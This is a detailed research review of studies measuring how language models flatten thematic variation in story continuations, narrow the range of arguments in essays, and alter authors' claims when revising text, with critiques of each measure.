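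The base model's late scores may not be a good measure of theme, however. Its continuations of New Yorker stories averaged only 12 sentences, against 56 for the human authors and 43 for the RLVR model, and its sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 for the human authors. A three-sentence ending has two jumps, too few to estimate their spread reliably, and a very long sentence can blend several subjects into one point. The sampling temperature of 1.2, which gives unlikely words a better chance than the usual 1.0, may have added to the disorder. Dividing each text into parts of equal length would remove the problem of long sentences. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) does this with the same embedding model, dividing every chapter and every imagined continuation into 20 equal parts.

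### Length, prompt and word order

Because the RLVR endings are somewhat shorter than the original endings, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, controlling for the number of sentences. The difference in CV stayed at about 0.023.

The prompt is a more serious worry, since only the post-trained versions had an instruction. The researchers therefore put the same instruction, as plain text, before the base model's prefix. If the instruction caused the flattening, adding it should have lowered the base model's CV towards the post-trained figures. On the matched New Yorker stories, the CV rose from 0.093 to 0.100, close to the human authors' 0.101 and well above the 0.079 of the DPO and RLVR versions. It hardly changed on the other two collections. The instruction therefore does not explain the fall in thematic variation.

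A third check tests whether the CV depends on sentence order. The researchers shuffled the sentences of each New Yorker ending 200 times and recalculated the CV. The CV was 0.023 higher in the original order than in the shuffled order for the authors' endings, but only 0.005 higher for the RLVR model's. Authors evidently group related sentences and then move on to something else, and the model does this much less.

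Subtracting these figures from the scores implies that the authors' endings would score about 0.081 if their sentences were shuffled, the same as the RLVR model's endings in their original order. Roughly four-fifths of an author's CV therefore does not depend on sentence order. The excess over the shuffled text is probably a better measure of rhythm than the plain CV, and it separates authors from the model much more sharply.

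The effect also appears in models other than OLMo. The team compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and each tuned version had a lower CV than its base version on all three collections. The size of the drop varied widely. On the New Yorker stories, CV fell from 0.084 to 0.068 for Llama but only from 0.096 to 0.095 for Gemma.

### Emotion, style and sameness

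Li and colleagues also used a classifier to give each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Labels of conflict, surprise or curiosity covered 41 per cent of sentences in the New Yorker authors' endings, 79 per cent in the base model's and 21 per cent in the RLVR model's. Neutral sentences made up 29 per cent of the authors' endings and 45 per cent of the RLVR model's. Fear and sadness did not decline, so post-training did not reduce every kind of emotion. The classifier chose the right one of four broad groups only 66 per cent of the time, but its mistakes should more often shrink the difference between authors and models than create one.

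To measure style, the team used embeddings that reflect how a sentence is written more than what it is about. The New Yorker authors' endings varied from story to story about twice as much as the RLVR model's. Some of that difference is expected, since many writers produced the authors' endings and one model produced the others. But the RLVR model's five continuations of a single prefix also varied less than half as much as the base model's five, and that comparison doesn't involve human writers. The prompt affects variation in style more than variation in theme. Adding the instruction alone cut the base model's style variation on New Yorker stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times.

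Newer and larger models also write stories that resemble one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares amateur stories written for Reddit prompts with stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote for the same prompts. An automatic judge was given a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate with the closer narrative. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the judge chose it 80 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the larger models, but 30.8 per cent for people. Among three post-trained versions of a smaller OLMo model, the supervised version's stories were the least alike. Raising the temperature made the supervised version's stories more varied but had little effect on the DPO and RL versions.

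The preference data may be part of the cause. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 11 words, including Elias, Mara and "lighthouse", occur in 88.3 per cent of them. The words are uncommon in published literature and pre-training data but appear in preference data that all four models have probably used. This would fit the drop in variation at the DPO stage, but it cannot explain the thematic flattening that supervised fine-tuning had already produced. Li's team did not examine the training data.

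### Unevenness and keeping to the theme

A continuation keeps the author's theme if it continues to develop the subjects introduced in the prefix. The CV does not test this, because it never compares the continuation sentence by sentence with the prefix or the author's ending. The ferry essay, which uses invented distances, shows the consequence.

| Five-sentence continuation | Jumps | CV |
|---|---|---|
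| All on the ferry | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |
| Four on the ferry, one on Ruth's childhood | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Four on cameras, one on soup | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Five unrelated subjects | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0 |

The continuation about cameras and soup scores the same as the one about Ruth, although it drops the ferry in its first sentence. The score does not include the transition from the end of the prefix to the beginning of the continuation. The most faithful continuation and the most chaotic one both score 0.

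A model that wanders from its theme could thus reach the human figure of 0.105, while one that keeps closely to its theme could fall well short. *StoryScope*, which compared 61,608 human and AI stories, found that the AI stories state their themes more explicitly. An ending that does this may be flat by Li's measure because it stays on its subject throughout.

The examples that Li and colleagues print, which they chose because the gaps are large, suggest what the measure picks up. In one story, friends are drinking in a pub. The author cuts straight from that evening to election day, while the RLVR model stays in the pub for one long exchange of ideas (0.25 against 0.14). In another, a snorkeller is wishing the moment would last when a bell rings for lunch. The model instead steadily builds suspense about a shadow on the sand (0.42 against 0.11). Many readers would probably find the model's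 versions easier to follow, though they are less like what the authors wrote. The study did not ask readers, so we don't know whether they would notice the flattening or mind it.

Evidence from audiences suggests that the best speed of movement between subjects depends on the genre and the place in the text. Toubia, Berger and Eliashberg (2021), in *How Quantifying the Shapes of Stories Predicts their Success*, analysed almost 50,000 texts and found that audiences preferred films and television shows that moved faster, whereas academic papers that moved faster attracted fewer citations. Laurino Dos Santos and Berger (2022), in *The Speed of Stories*, found that slow movement helps at the beginning of a narrative and fast movement helps towards the end. The CV ignores when a jump comes, so a story that starts slowly and ends fast can score the same as one that does the reverse.

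The result has some independent support as a description of how machine prose differs from human prose. *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2026) measured the standard deviation of the jumps between overlapping windows of text and found it higher for human writing than for machine writing in all three of its collections (0.054 against 0.043, 0.062 against 0.052, and 0.039 against 0.035). The human and machine scores overlap heavily in the last collection. None of the three consists mainly of short stories, so the pattern seems to extend beyond fiction.

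Machine fiction can be flatter than human fiction in its movement between subjects but more erratic in its scene-setting. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) tracked descriptions of atmosphere across ten sections of each story. They stayed roughly level in human stories and fluctuated considerably in those by GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, partly because the researchers had the models write chapter by chapter.

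A measure of theme needs a fixed point of comparison. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of thought disorder in transcripts of speech, computes each sentence's similarity to the sentence before it, to the average of the whole transcript, and to a running average of everything so far. The running average is meant to catch gradual drift, but it moves with the text. By the time the ferry essay reaches cameras, its running average already includes the birds. For a continuation, the average of the prefix alone would be a steadier reference, and the ending about cameras and soup would score badly from its first sentence. The author's ending that cuts from the pub to election day might also score badly, so a continuation's score would need to be compared with the score of the author's own ending. Tests on much longer documents don't need an author's ending because they assign the theme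 in advance and check each section against it.

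## Essays written from an author's main argument

An essay can stay on its subject but stop supporting its author's argument, as the ferry essay does when its last paragraph recommends closing the ferry. In *Argument Collapse* (June 2026), Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument and checked whether the models defended it with the writer's own reasons. They mainly wanted to know whether essays by different models all make the same argument, so most of their figures measure variety rather than faithfulness to one author.

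### Debates, models and prompts

The human essays come from two American publications that invited several writers to answer the same question. Of these, 1,039 come from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, and have a median length of 352 words. The other 448 are replies from 61 Boston Review forums, with a median of 1,150 words. The team excluded questions whose answers tend to change within a year, because the models wrote much later than the people did.

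Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Each model worked under three prompts.

| Prompt | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The debate question | One essay |
| Diversity | The debate question | A set of essays that differ as much as possible |
| Position guide | The question, plus one human writer's main argument, short biography and tone | One essay, as that writer would write it |

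Gemini 3 Flash prepared the guides from the human essays and anonymised the biographies. A guide for the ferry essay might describe a retired nurse who writes in a plain, practical tone and mainly argues that Wenmouth should keep its ferry. Under the prompt, the model must not shift to another thesis. The guide does not list the writer's supporting reasons, so the model has to find its own.

### Matching one argument with another

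Gemini 3 Flash also summarized every essay, human or generated, in one sentence for the main argument and one for each sub-argument. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and gave each pair one of four labels. The invented examples below compare other main arguments with "The council should keep paying for the ferry".

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same position in other words | "Council money for the ferry should continue." |
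| Strong overlap | The same core proposal, with additions | "The council should keep paying for the ferry and add a late sailing." |
| Weak overlap | The same general stance, but a different central proposal | "The hospital should pay to keep the ferry running." |
| Different | Opposite positions, or no shared stance | "The council should stop paying and widen the road." |

Two arguments match if the label is "equivalent" or "strong overlap". The kappas given earlier for the two human annotators, 0.61 on the four labels and 0.80 on match or no match, come from 100 pairs. On match or no match, Gemini's kappa with each annotator was 0.86, slightly higher than the annotators' kappa with each other. But all 100 pairs were main arguments. The judge also labeled tens of thousands of sub-argument pairs, and those labels were not checked in the same way.

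When the judge matched A with B and B with C, it also matched A with C in only 64 per cent of cases. The team's main measure avoids this problem by counting only direct matches.

### The unique rate

The unique rate is the share of a group's arguments that nobody else in the group makes. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate the rate for random samples of a fixed size m:

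U(m) = (1/n) × Σᵢ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each term is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

Suppose five people write about the ferry. Two make arguments that match nobody else's, and the other three all say that the council should keep paying. In a sample of three, each of the two unmatched arguments is always unique. Each of the other three is unique only if the rest of the sample is the two unmatched arguments. That is one of the six possible pairs from the remaining four arguments, so the chance is 1/6. The unique rate is (1 + 1 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 5 = 0.5. With all five arguments in the sample, it would be 2/5, or 0.4.

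### Main arguments

In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' under the plain prompt. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote about religious purification rituals, or about the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

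The gap in variety between human and model arguments is real, but the study's design widens it. The team reduced each model's several essays on a question to one representative main argument, which removed the model's occasional unusual answers before the comparison, but it counted every human writer's argument. Editors also chose the human writers, probably with a range of views in mind, so a random group of readers might have agreed with one another more.

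The models can produce other arguments when given the diversity prompt. The share of main arguments that were unique among a model's own essays then ranged from 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 82 per cent for Gemini. But each model covered only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1 per cent of the arguments made by several people and 67.8 per cent of those made by only one person. A model is therefore least likely to reach an author's conclusion without help when the author's thesis is unusual.

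In debates with two clear sides, 76.1 per cent of human essays also took a strong position, compared with 63.4 per cent of the models' essays under the plain prompt and 66.4 per cent under the diversity prompt.

### How many of the writer's reasons the models found

Essays with different conclusions need different reasons, so to study the reasons alone, the team picked 16 New York Times debates in which at least three human writers shared a main argument and all five models had also produced it. These debates contain 62 human essays, with about 4.6 sub-arguments each.

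| Essays in the group | Unique sub-arguments |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% |
| Five models, plain prompt | 9.1% |
| Five models, diversity prompt | 22.9% |
| Five models, all with the same writer's guide | 6.8% |
| One model, with guides from different writers | 18.4% |

When all five models worked from one writer's guide, they gave almost the same reasons. When one model worked from different writers' guides, its reasons varied more, but less than half as much as the writers' own reasons did. In 16 Boston Review forums, without guides, the rates were 42.2 per cent for people and 16.3 per cent for models.

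These figures show that the guided essays resemble one another. The team also measured how many of the human writer's own reasons the essays contain, by counting each writer's sub-arguments that matched something in a model's essays for that debate.

| Model | Matched, plain prompt | Matched, position guide | Equivalent, plain prompt | Equivalent, position guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.6% | 44.1% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
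| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 44.8% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.5% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 39.6% | 45.0% | 9.7% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.8% | 9.2% | 12.6% |

With a guide, the models supplied about two of a typical writer's 4.6 reasons, and fewer than one of them in an equivalent form. The guide raised the match rate by about five percentage points on average, and by almost nothing for GPT-5.5.

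Even these rates are generous, because the team compared each writer with all of a model's essays for the debate. Between three and seven writers per debate qualified, so a reason counts as found even if it appeared only in an essay the model wrote from another writer's guide. The rate couldn't be higher, and would probably be lower, if each writer were compared only with the essay written from their own guide.

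The choice of debates also limits the result. In all 16, the models had already reached the shared main argument without a guide, so the guide added little new information. A guide might help much more when the writer's thesis is unusual, since the model would otherwise argue for something else, but the study does not measure this.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues measured how many reasons two people share when they argue for the same side. In 26 debates with clear sides, pairs of human essays in favour shared 40.5 per cent of their sub-arguments, and pairs against shared 35.0 per cent. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 45 per cent above, because the debates are different and each comparison involves two essays rather than a pool. But they suggest that a model with a writer's guide finds little more of that writer's reasoning than a stranger on the same side would.

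The models probably missed the more particular reasons. When the team had Gemini contrast human and generated sub-arguments, the human ones more often named a case, a cause or a concrete remedy, such as bicycle lanes separated from cars, while the generated ones more often cited what "research indicates" or an abstract principle. A model with a guide to the ferry essay could easily argue that a town needs access to its hospital, but it would not have the information that ninety people cross on a winter weekday, or that the consultant's figures left out the hospital traffic.

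The low variety among five models given the same guide suggests that the guides hold the models to a position, but the study doesn't count how many essays kept the assigned main argument. *Stance Drift* (2026) found that models consistently failed to preserve an original position, and that changing the prompt, format and sampling method only partly helped. Models often had trouble with negated statements and with propositions containing words such as "ban". Some of the apparent drift may be measurement error, because a program can mistake a cautious supporting argument for an opposing one.

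### Paragraph roles

To compare the essays' structure, the team had Gemini 3 Flash label each paragraph's role as thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication or proposal. A paragraph could have two roles or none. The team then counted how often one role followed another.

| Transition | Human, New York Times | Models, New York Times | Human, Boston Review | Models, Boston Review |
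|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support to support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| Support to proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |
| Rebuttal to rebuttal | 21.2% | 10.9% | 32.4% | 52.0% |

In both collections, the models followed a paragraph of support with a proposal more than twice as often as people did. The pattern for rebuttals reversed between the short essays and the long ones, so not every difference is a fixed trait of the models.

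These labels are the least reliable in the study. Two members of the team labelled 83 paragraphs and agreed exactly on 54.2 per cent of them (kappa 0.49), and Gemini agreed with their settled labels on 51.3 per cent (kappa 0.44). Exact agreement is harder to reach when a paragraph can have two roles. Random errors would tend to shrink the gap between people and models, but a systematic error could create it, for instance if the judge recognised a proposal more readily when a model had phrased it.

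The position guides gave the essays a writer's thesis and tone but hardly changed how the essays were built. In a second set of labels, which classify how each paragraph is written, 89.1 per cent of paragraphs in guided New York Times essays were argumentation rather than explanation, narrative or description, compared with 71.5 per cent in the human essays. The judge was more reliable on these labels, with a kappa of 0.71.

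### What automatic evaluators prefer

An evaluator might still tell a good defence of the author's thesis from a poor one. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators. Three are reward models, which predict the answers people will prefer. The other three are LLM judges. Two of these apply general-purpose comparison protocols, and the third averages 15 ratings of argument quality.

The team first compared essays that shared a main argument with another essay in the same debate to essays whose main argument was unique. It then compared human and generated essays with equivalent main arguments. The table gives the share of debates in which each evaluator preferred the shared argument in the first comparison and the generated essay in the second.

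| Evaluator | Shared over unique argument, human essays | Generated over human essay, same argument |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 100.0% |
| MT-Bench protocol | 64.3% | 89.3% |
| WildBench protocol | 70.3% | 89.5% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 96.2% |
| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% (not significant) | 50.7% (not significant) |

The generated essays may be better in some respects, and the team does not claim that unusual arguments are better. But if a researcher used the argument-quality judge to compare an author's real ending with a model's continuation, the author's ending would probably score lower, especially when the thesis is uncommon. A high score would therefore not show that the model had carried on the author's argument.

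Older essays show a similar pattern. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,375 essays by school students with 1,000 by models such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini. It measured each claim's rarity by its distance from its five nearest neighbours among all the essays' claims. The generated essays had less rare claims, averaging 0.037 against 0.170 for the students, but scored higher for coherence and logic, at 0.998 out of 1 against 0.609.

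Rarity and quality correlated at −0.67. Inoshita and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, but it may largely reflect the gap between the two groups of writers. GPT-4.1 mini judged quality and had also written some of the essays. In addition, a student's claim can be rare because it is muddled.

### Variety is not faithfulness

The unique rates do not show that models cannot follow an author's argument, because variety can fall as faithfulness rises. Suppose five models each finish the ferry essay. If all five conclude that the council should keep the ferry, for the author's reasons, their unique rate is zero and all five are faithful. If all five recommend closing it, the rate is also zero, but none is faithful. If they reach five different conclusions, the rate is 1, and at most one can match the author's. Faithful models continuing the same text would therefore produce a low unique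 rate.

The share of a writer's reasons that a model finds comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but a thesis with a biography gives the model much less to be faithful to than a long prefix, which contains some of the author's evidence, the objections already conceded, and the terms of the dispute. A model given only the thesis and biography can write a sound essay from other reasons, and it would be unfair to call that a failure. The same essay could be a failure as the continuation of a prefix if it ignored or contradicted the evidence already presented. The extra text might also make the task easier, so the 45 per cent does not predict whether a model would do better or worse at continuing an essay.

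Giving a model a description of an author also doesn't make it write like that author. *PersonalBench* (2026) describes a blogger who looked back at the previous year in a short introduction to a list of links. A model working from a profile of the blogger opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on growth and change. Its text was informal, like the blogger's, but still sounded like a model. This comparison concerns style, and a model could in principle copy an author's style while arguing against the author's thesis.

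### Essays that a person starts and a model finishes

No published study appears to score the argument structure of continuations of half-written essays, though several come close. *M4GT-Bench* (2024) uses student essays that GPT and LLaMA-2 models completed after people had written up to half the words. *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education* (2023) also uses essays that a person began and ChatGPT finished. Both studies scored only how well detectors found the switch from human to machine text, as in the boundary game. For *Mind the Gap* (2023), researchers removed one sentence from learners' arguments, and annotators judged whether the remaining premises still gave enough reason to accept the conclusion. This tests whether an argument is complete, but only one sentence is missing.

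Other evaluations look at whole texts. One item on the checklist in *HelloBench* (2024) covers whether an essay's viewpoints stay aligned throughout, but it also covers the evidence, logic and conclusion, so a low score does not show which of these failed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human and generated debates on 60 topics and measured how far the values one side appeals to, such as security or equality, shift between its first turn and its last. A researcher could apply the same idea to an essay's opening and its continuation, although two essays can appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions.

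The same problem affects lists of sub-arguments. In the 26 debates with clear sides, generated essays on opposite sides shared 12.7 per cent of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5 per cent for human essays. Two generated essays on pedigree dogs both blame breed standards that reward appearance over health, but one calls breeding to those standards ethically bankrupt and the other argues for reforming the practice rather than ending it. A continuation of the ferry essay could repeat every reason in the prefix, conclude that the ferry should close, and still score well for matching sub-arguments.

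A graph of the argument would show the reversal, because it records what each reason supports. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, build such graphs automatically. Their system picks out the main conclusion, finds the statements that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each of those statements. It can also mark an undercut, which accepts a premise but denies that the conclusion follows from it. If someone concludes from a wet lawn that it rained, "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut.

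With this tool, a researcher could cut each Boston Review essay off partway, have a model finish it, and compare the graph of the opening with the graphs of the model's ending and the author's own. This would show whether the main conclusion survives and whether the new reasons support or attack the old ones. The comparison needs the author's ending because authors sometimes change direction on purpose. It would also depend on accurate extraction, and someone would have to filter out the trivial unstated premises that the system can add. Giving a model more of the author's text would not necessarily keep it to the author's argument, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes models that changed an essay's claims when asked only to correct its grammar.

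## An author's argument after a model has revised it

A finished essay already contains the author's whole argument, so when a model revises it, a researcher can list the claims and reasons and look for each one in the revision. A free continuation does not allow this, because the author's own ending is only one of many that could follow the prefix. Kim and colleagues' models had to supply their own reasons for a writer's thesis, whereas a revising model's input includes the author's reasons, even those it drops.

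Revision is also easier than continuation, since a model can keep an argument by copying it. A model that loses arguments in revision would probably lose them in continuation too, but one that preserves them might still stray from the argument when it has to write the next page.

### Essays written with a chatbot at hand

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (March 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available to use as they liked. In the second group, 28 people said the model had written less than 40 per cent of their text, which the researchers checked against the chat records. The rest were heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

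The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51 per cent. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were.

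This does not show that the model moved anyone towards neutrality. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been readier to let it write. The questionnaire before the task covered writing and AI but not money, so the researchers could not compare an essay with its author's earlier view. One heavy user, whose essay the researchers describe as neutral and balanced, supplied the thesis that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring happiness. The model had suggested similar ideas just before, so it is hard to say whose position it was.

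A larger experiment that did record people's opinions first found a different effect. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the writers could edit it. Readers who did not know the source rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme, and their confidence 7.8 points higher, when they read the AI-assisted versions.

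Readers' impressions changed less when the model had more of the writer's own text. Across 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 4.8 when it rewrote the full paragraph. Writing with a model therefore does not always produce neutral text. The result may depend on whether the writer brings a position to the model or asks it an open question.

### The same drafts, revised by students and by models

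The second part of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* comes closer to isolating the model's effect. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student wrote a first draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

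They measured changes in meaning by computing one embedding for each whole draft, rather than one for each sentence as in the theme measure. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into an area with no human essays.

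To measure change of vocabulary, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P is each word's share of the first draft, Q is its share of the revision, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the positional measure described earlier. JSD is zero if both drafts use the same words in the same proportions. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5-mini's score was nearly three times the students'.

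Neither measure distinguishes a changed argument from a changed style. If a model rewrote the ferry essay in formal prose and kept every reason, both scores would rise. JSD, like BLEU, would barely change if the model switched "keep" to "close".

The instructions also matter more than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers describe the "minimal" prompt as asking only for necessary corrections, but it told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. With this prompt, Claude Haiku's JSD was 0.570, higher than for the general revision. Without the expert's comments, a separate prompt to revise for grammar moved the embeddings by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" prompt.

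Adding the expert's comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the shift, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini, as measured with a different embedding model. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models had conflicting instructions. The study's finding that models change meaning even when asked only for grammar edits is strongest when the grammar prompt includes the expert's comments.

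Individual essays show more clearly what happened to the arguments. In one, a student argued that self-driving cars are dangerous and too expensive. The table compares the endings of five versions of that essay.

| Version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Student's first draft | The cars will hinder society more than they help it |
| Student's own revision | The same, word for word |
| GPT-5-mini, grammar | They are likely to hinder more than help "in the near term", and careful testing should continue |
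| GPT-5-mini, general revision | Their risks outweigh their advantages, so broad deployment should slow down |
| GPT-5-mini, "minimal" | They present "serious trade-offs", with real benefits for some groups |

The "minimal" version drops the student's verdict, and even the grammar version qualifies it. But the student's own revision also changed the argument. The student deleted a paragraph about the dangers to disabled passengers, which answered an objection, and added one about what hackers could do. All of GPT-5-mini's versions in the table kept the point about disabled passengers. An author's revision is therefore a useful guide to what the author wanted, but not a standard for judging how well a model preserved the first draft.

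A small edit can do more damage than a large one. In another essay, a student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready. The edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason for it, as in the last paragraph of the ferry essay.

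One prompt resembles a continuation test, telling the model that the text was only the first paragraph and asking it to finish the essay. But in the printed result, GPT-5-mini quotes a source that the student cited later in the draft, so the model apparently had the whole essay.

The paper's last analysis covers peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The researchers compared about 9,000 reviews that a detector classed as machine-written with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers. The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, although the paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point. The machine-written reviews mentioned reproducibility more often and clarity less often. All the reviews were new texts, so the comparison is about what reviewers value and doesn't test whether a model preserved anyone's argument.

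### Counting claims and premises

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. They used three successive drafts of a set of essays on self-driving cars, the 402 persuasive essays that Stab and Gurevych annotated, and 89 very short arguments in English and German. Their detailed results come from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, an open model from 2024, prompted with examples of improvements people had made.

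A classifier labelled each sentence as a major claim, a claim, a premise or none of these, with 77 per cent accuracy in English. Another program matched the sentences of the original with those of the rewrite to find which ones the model had merged or deleted. A third built a tree of discourse relations for each text, following rhetorical structure theory, and recorded the tree's depth (its number of levels). A language model scored each text from 1 to 5 for coherence and for persuasion. The table shows the average changes.

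| Measure | Second drafts, self-driving cars | Persuasive essays | Very short arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises per text | −6.55 | −2.54 | −0.11 |
| Claims per text | −0.16 | −0.42 | +1.13 |
| Merges per text | 6.76 | 3.11 | 0.47 |
| Deleted sentences per text | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Length | −27% | −5% | +40% |
| Depth of the tree | −22% | −19% | +17% |
| Coherence score | +33% | +6% | +23% |
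| Persuasion score | +91% | +33% | +31% |

In the longer texts, the number of premises and the tree depth fell while coherence and persuasion scores rose. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the model made the texts more focused without changing their meaning. Merged sentences explain much of the fall in premises, because the classifier gives each sentence one label. When a model joins two premises into one sentence, the count drops by one even if the text still gives both reasons. Texts with fewer sentences also tend to have shallower trees.

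Merging probably doesn't explain everything. The second drafts had 25 per cent fewer letters and their average word was 25 per cent longer, which implies roughly 40 per cent fewer words. Keeping every reason and its supporting detail in so much less text would be hard.

The persuasive essays were almost as long after revision, but the parser found 60 per cent fewer causal relations and 70 per cent fewer explanation relations. The model may have removed the links between reasons and conclusions, or only the words, such as "because", that help the parser find them. The parser identifies relations correctly only 58 per cent of the time, so we can't tell which from these figures.

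Huber and Niklaus also compared ten rewritten texts from each collection with the originals. They found that the model usually kept the structure and refined the existing content, but didn't repair weak arguments, such as a puzzling point about GPS misleading self-driving cars into driving down stairs. When an original cited references, the model sometimes invented more, which gives the argument support that the author never offered.

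In a separate test, the two readers compared 20 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the original. They preferred the rewrite 79 per cent of the time and agreed on 65.8 per cent of the pairs. If each chose the rewrite at about that rate, they would agree on 67 per cent by chance, so their kappa is close to zero. The overall preference for the rewrites may still be real, but the readers showed little or no agreement beyond chance about which rewrites were better than their originals.

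### A better score with a reason missing

The coherence judge is prompted to give a score based on clarity, relevance, logical consistency and validity of reasoning. It receives one text at a time, without the original, so it cannot detect that a revision has removed something. The constructed example below has an original paragraph and two rewrites.

> **Original.** Wenmouth should keep its ferry. The crossing takes twelve minutes and the road takes fifty. Many of the winter passengers are going to the hospital, my neighbour for one. And the road floods, not always, but at the spring tides, and then there is no road.
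>
> **Rewrite A.** Wenmouth should keep its ferry. With a crossing of only twelve minutes, against fifty by road, it offers hospital patients the fastest route to the care they need.
>
> **Rewrite B.** Wenmouth should keep its ferry. The crossing takes twelve minutes against fifty by road, many winter passengers are hospital patients, and at the spring tides the road floods and leaves no other route.

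Suppose the judge gives the original 3 for coherence and each rewrite 4, because both are tidier.

| Version | Sentences that count as premises | The author's reasons still present | Coherence score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | Speed, hospital patients, flooding | 3 |
| Rewrite A | 1 | Speed, hospital patients | 4 |
| Rewrite B | 1 | Speed, hospital patients, flooding | 4 |

The premise count and the coherence score are the same for both rewrites, although only A omits one of the author's reasons. If the council built a faster road that still flooded, the original would still give a reason to keep the ferry, but rewrite A would not.

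Showing the judge the original helps only if the instructions are precise. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the altered passage preserved the meaning of the original. In one condition the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in another a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. A third used the reworded passages and added a short checklist to the prompt, covering points such as certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved.

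| Judge | Only the planted change | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

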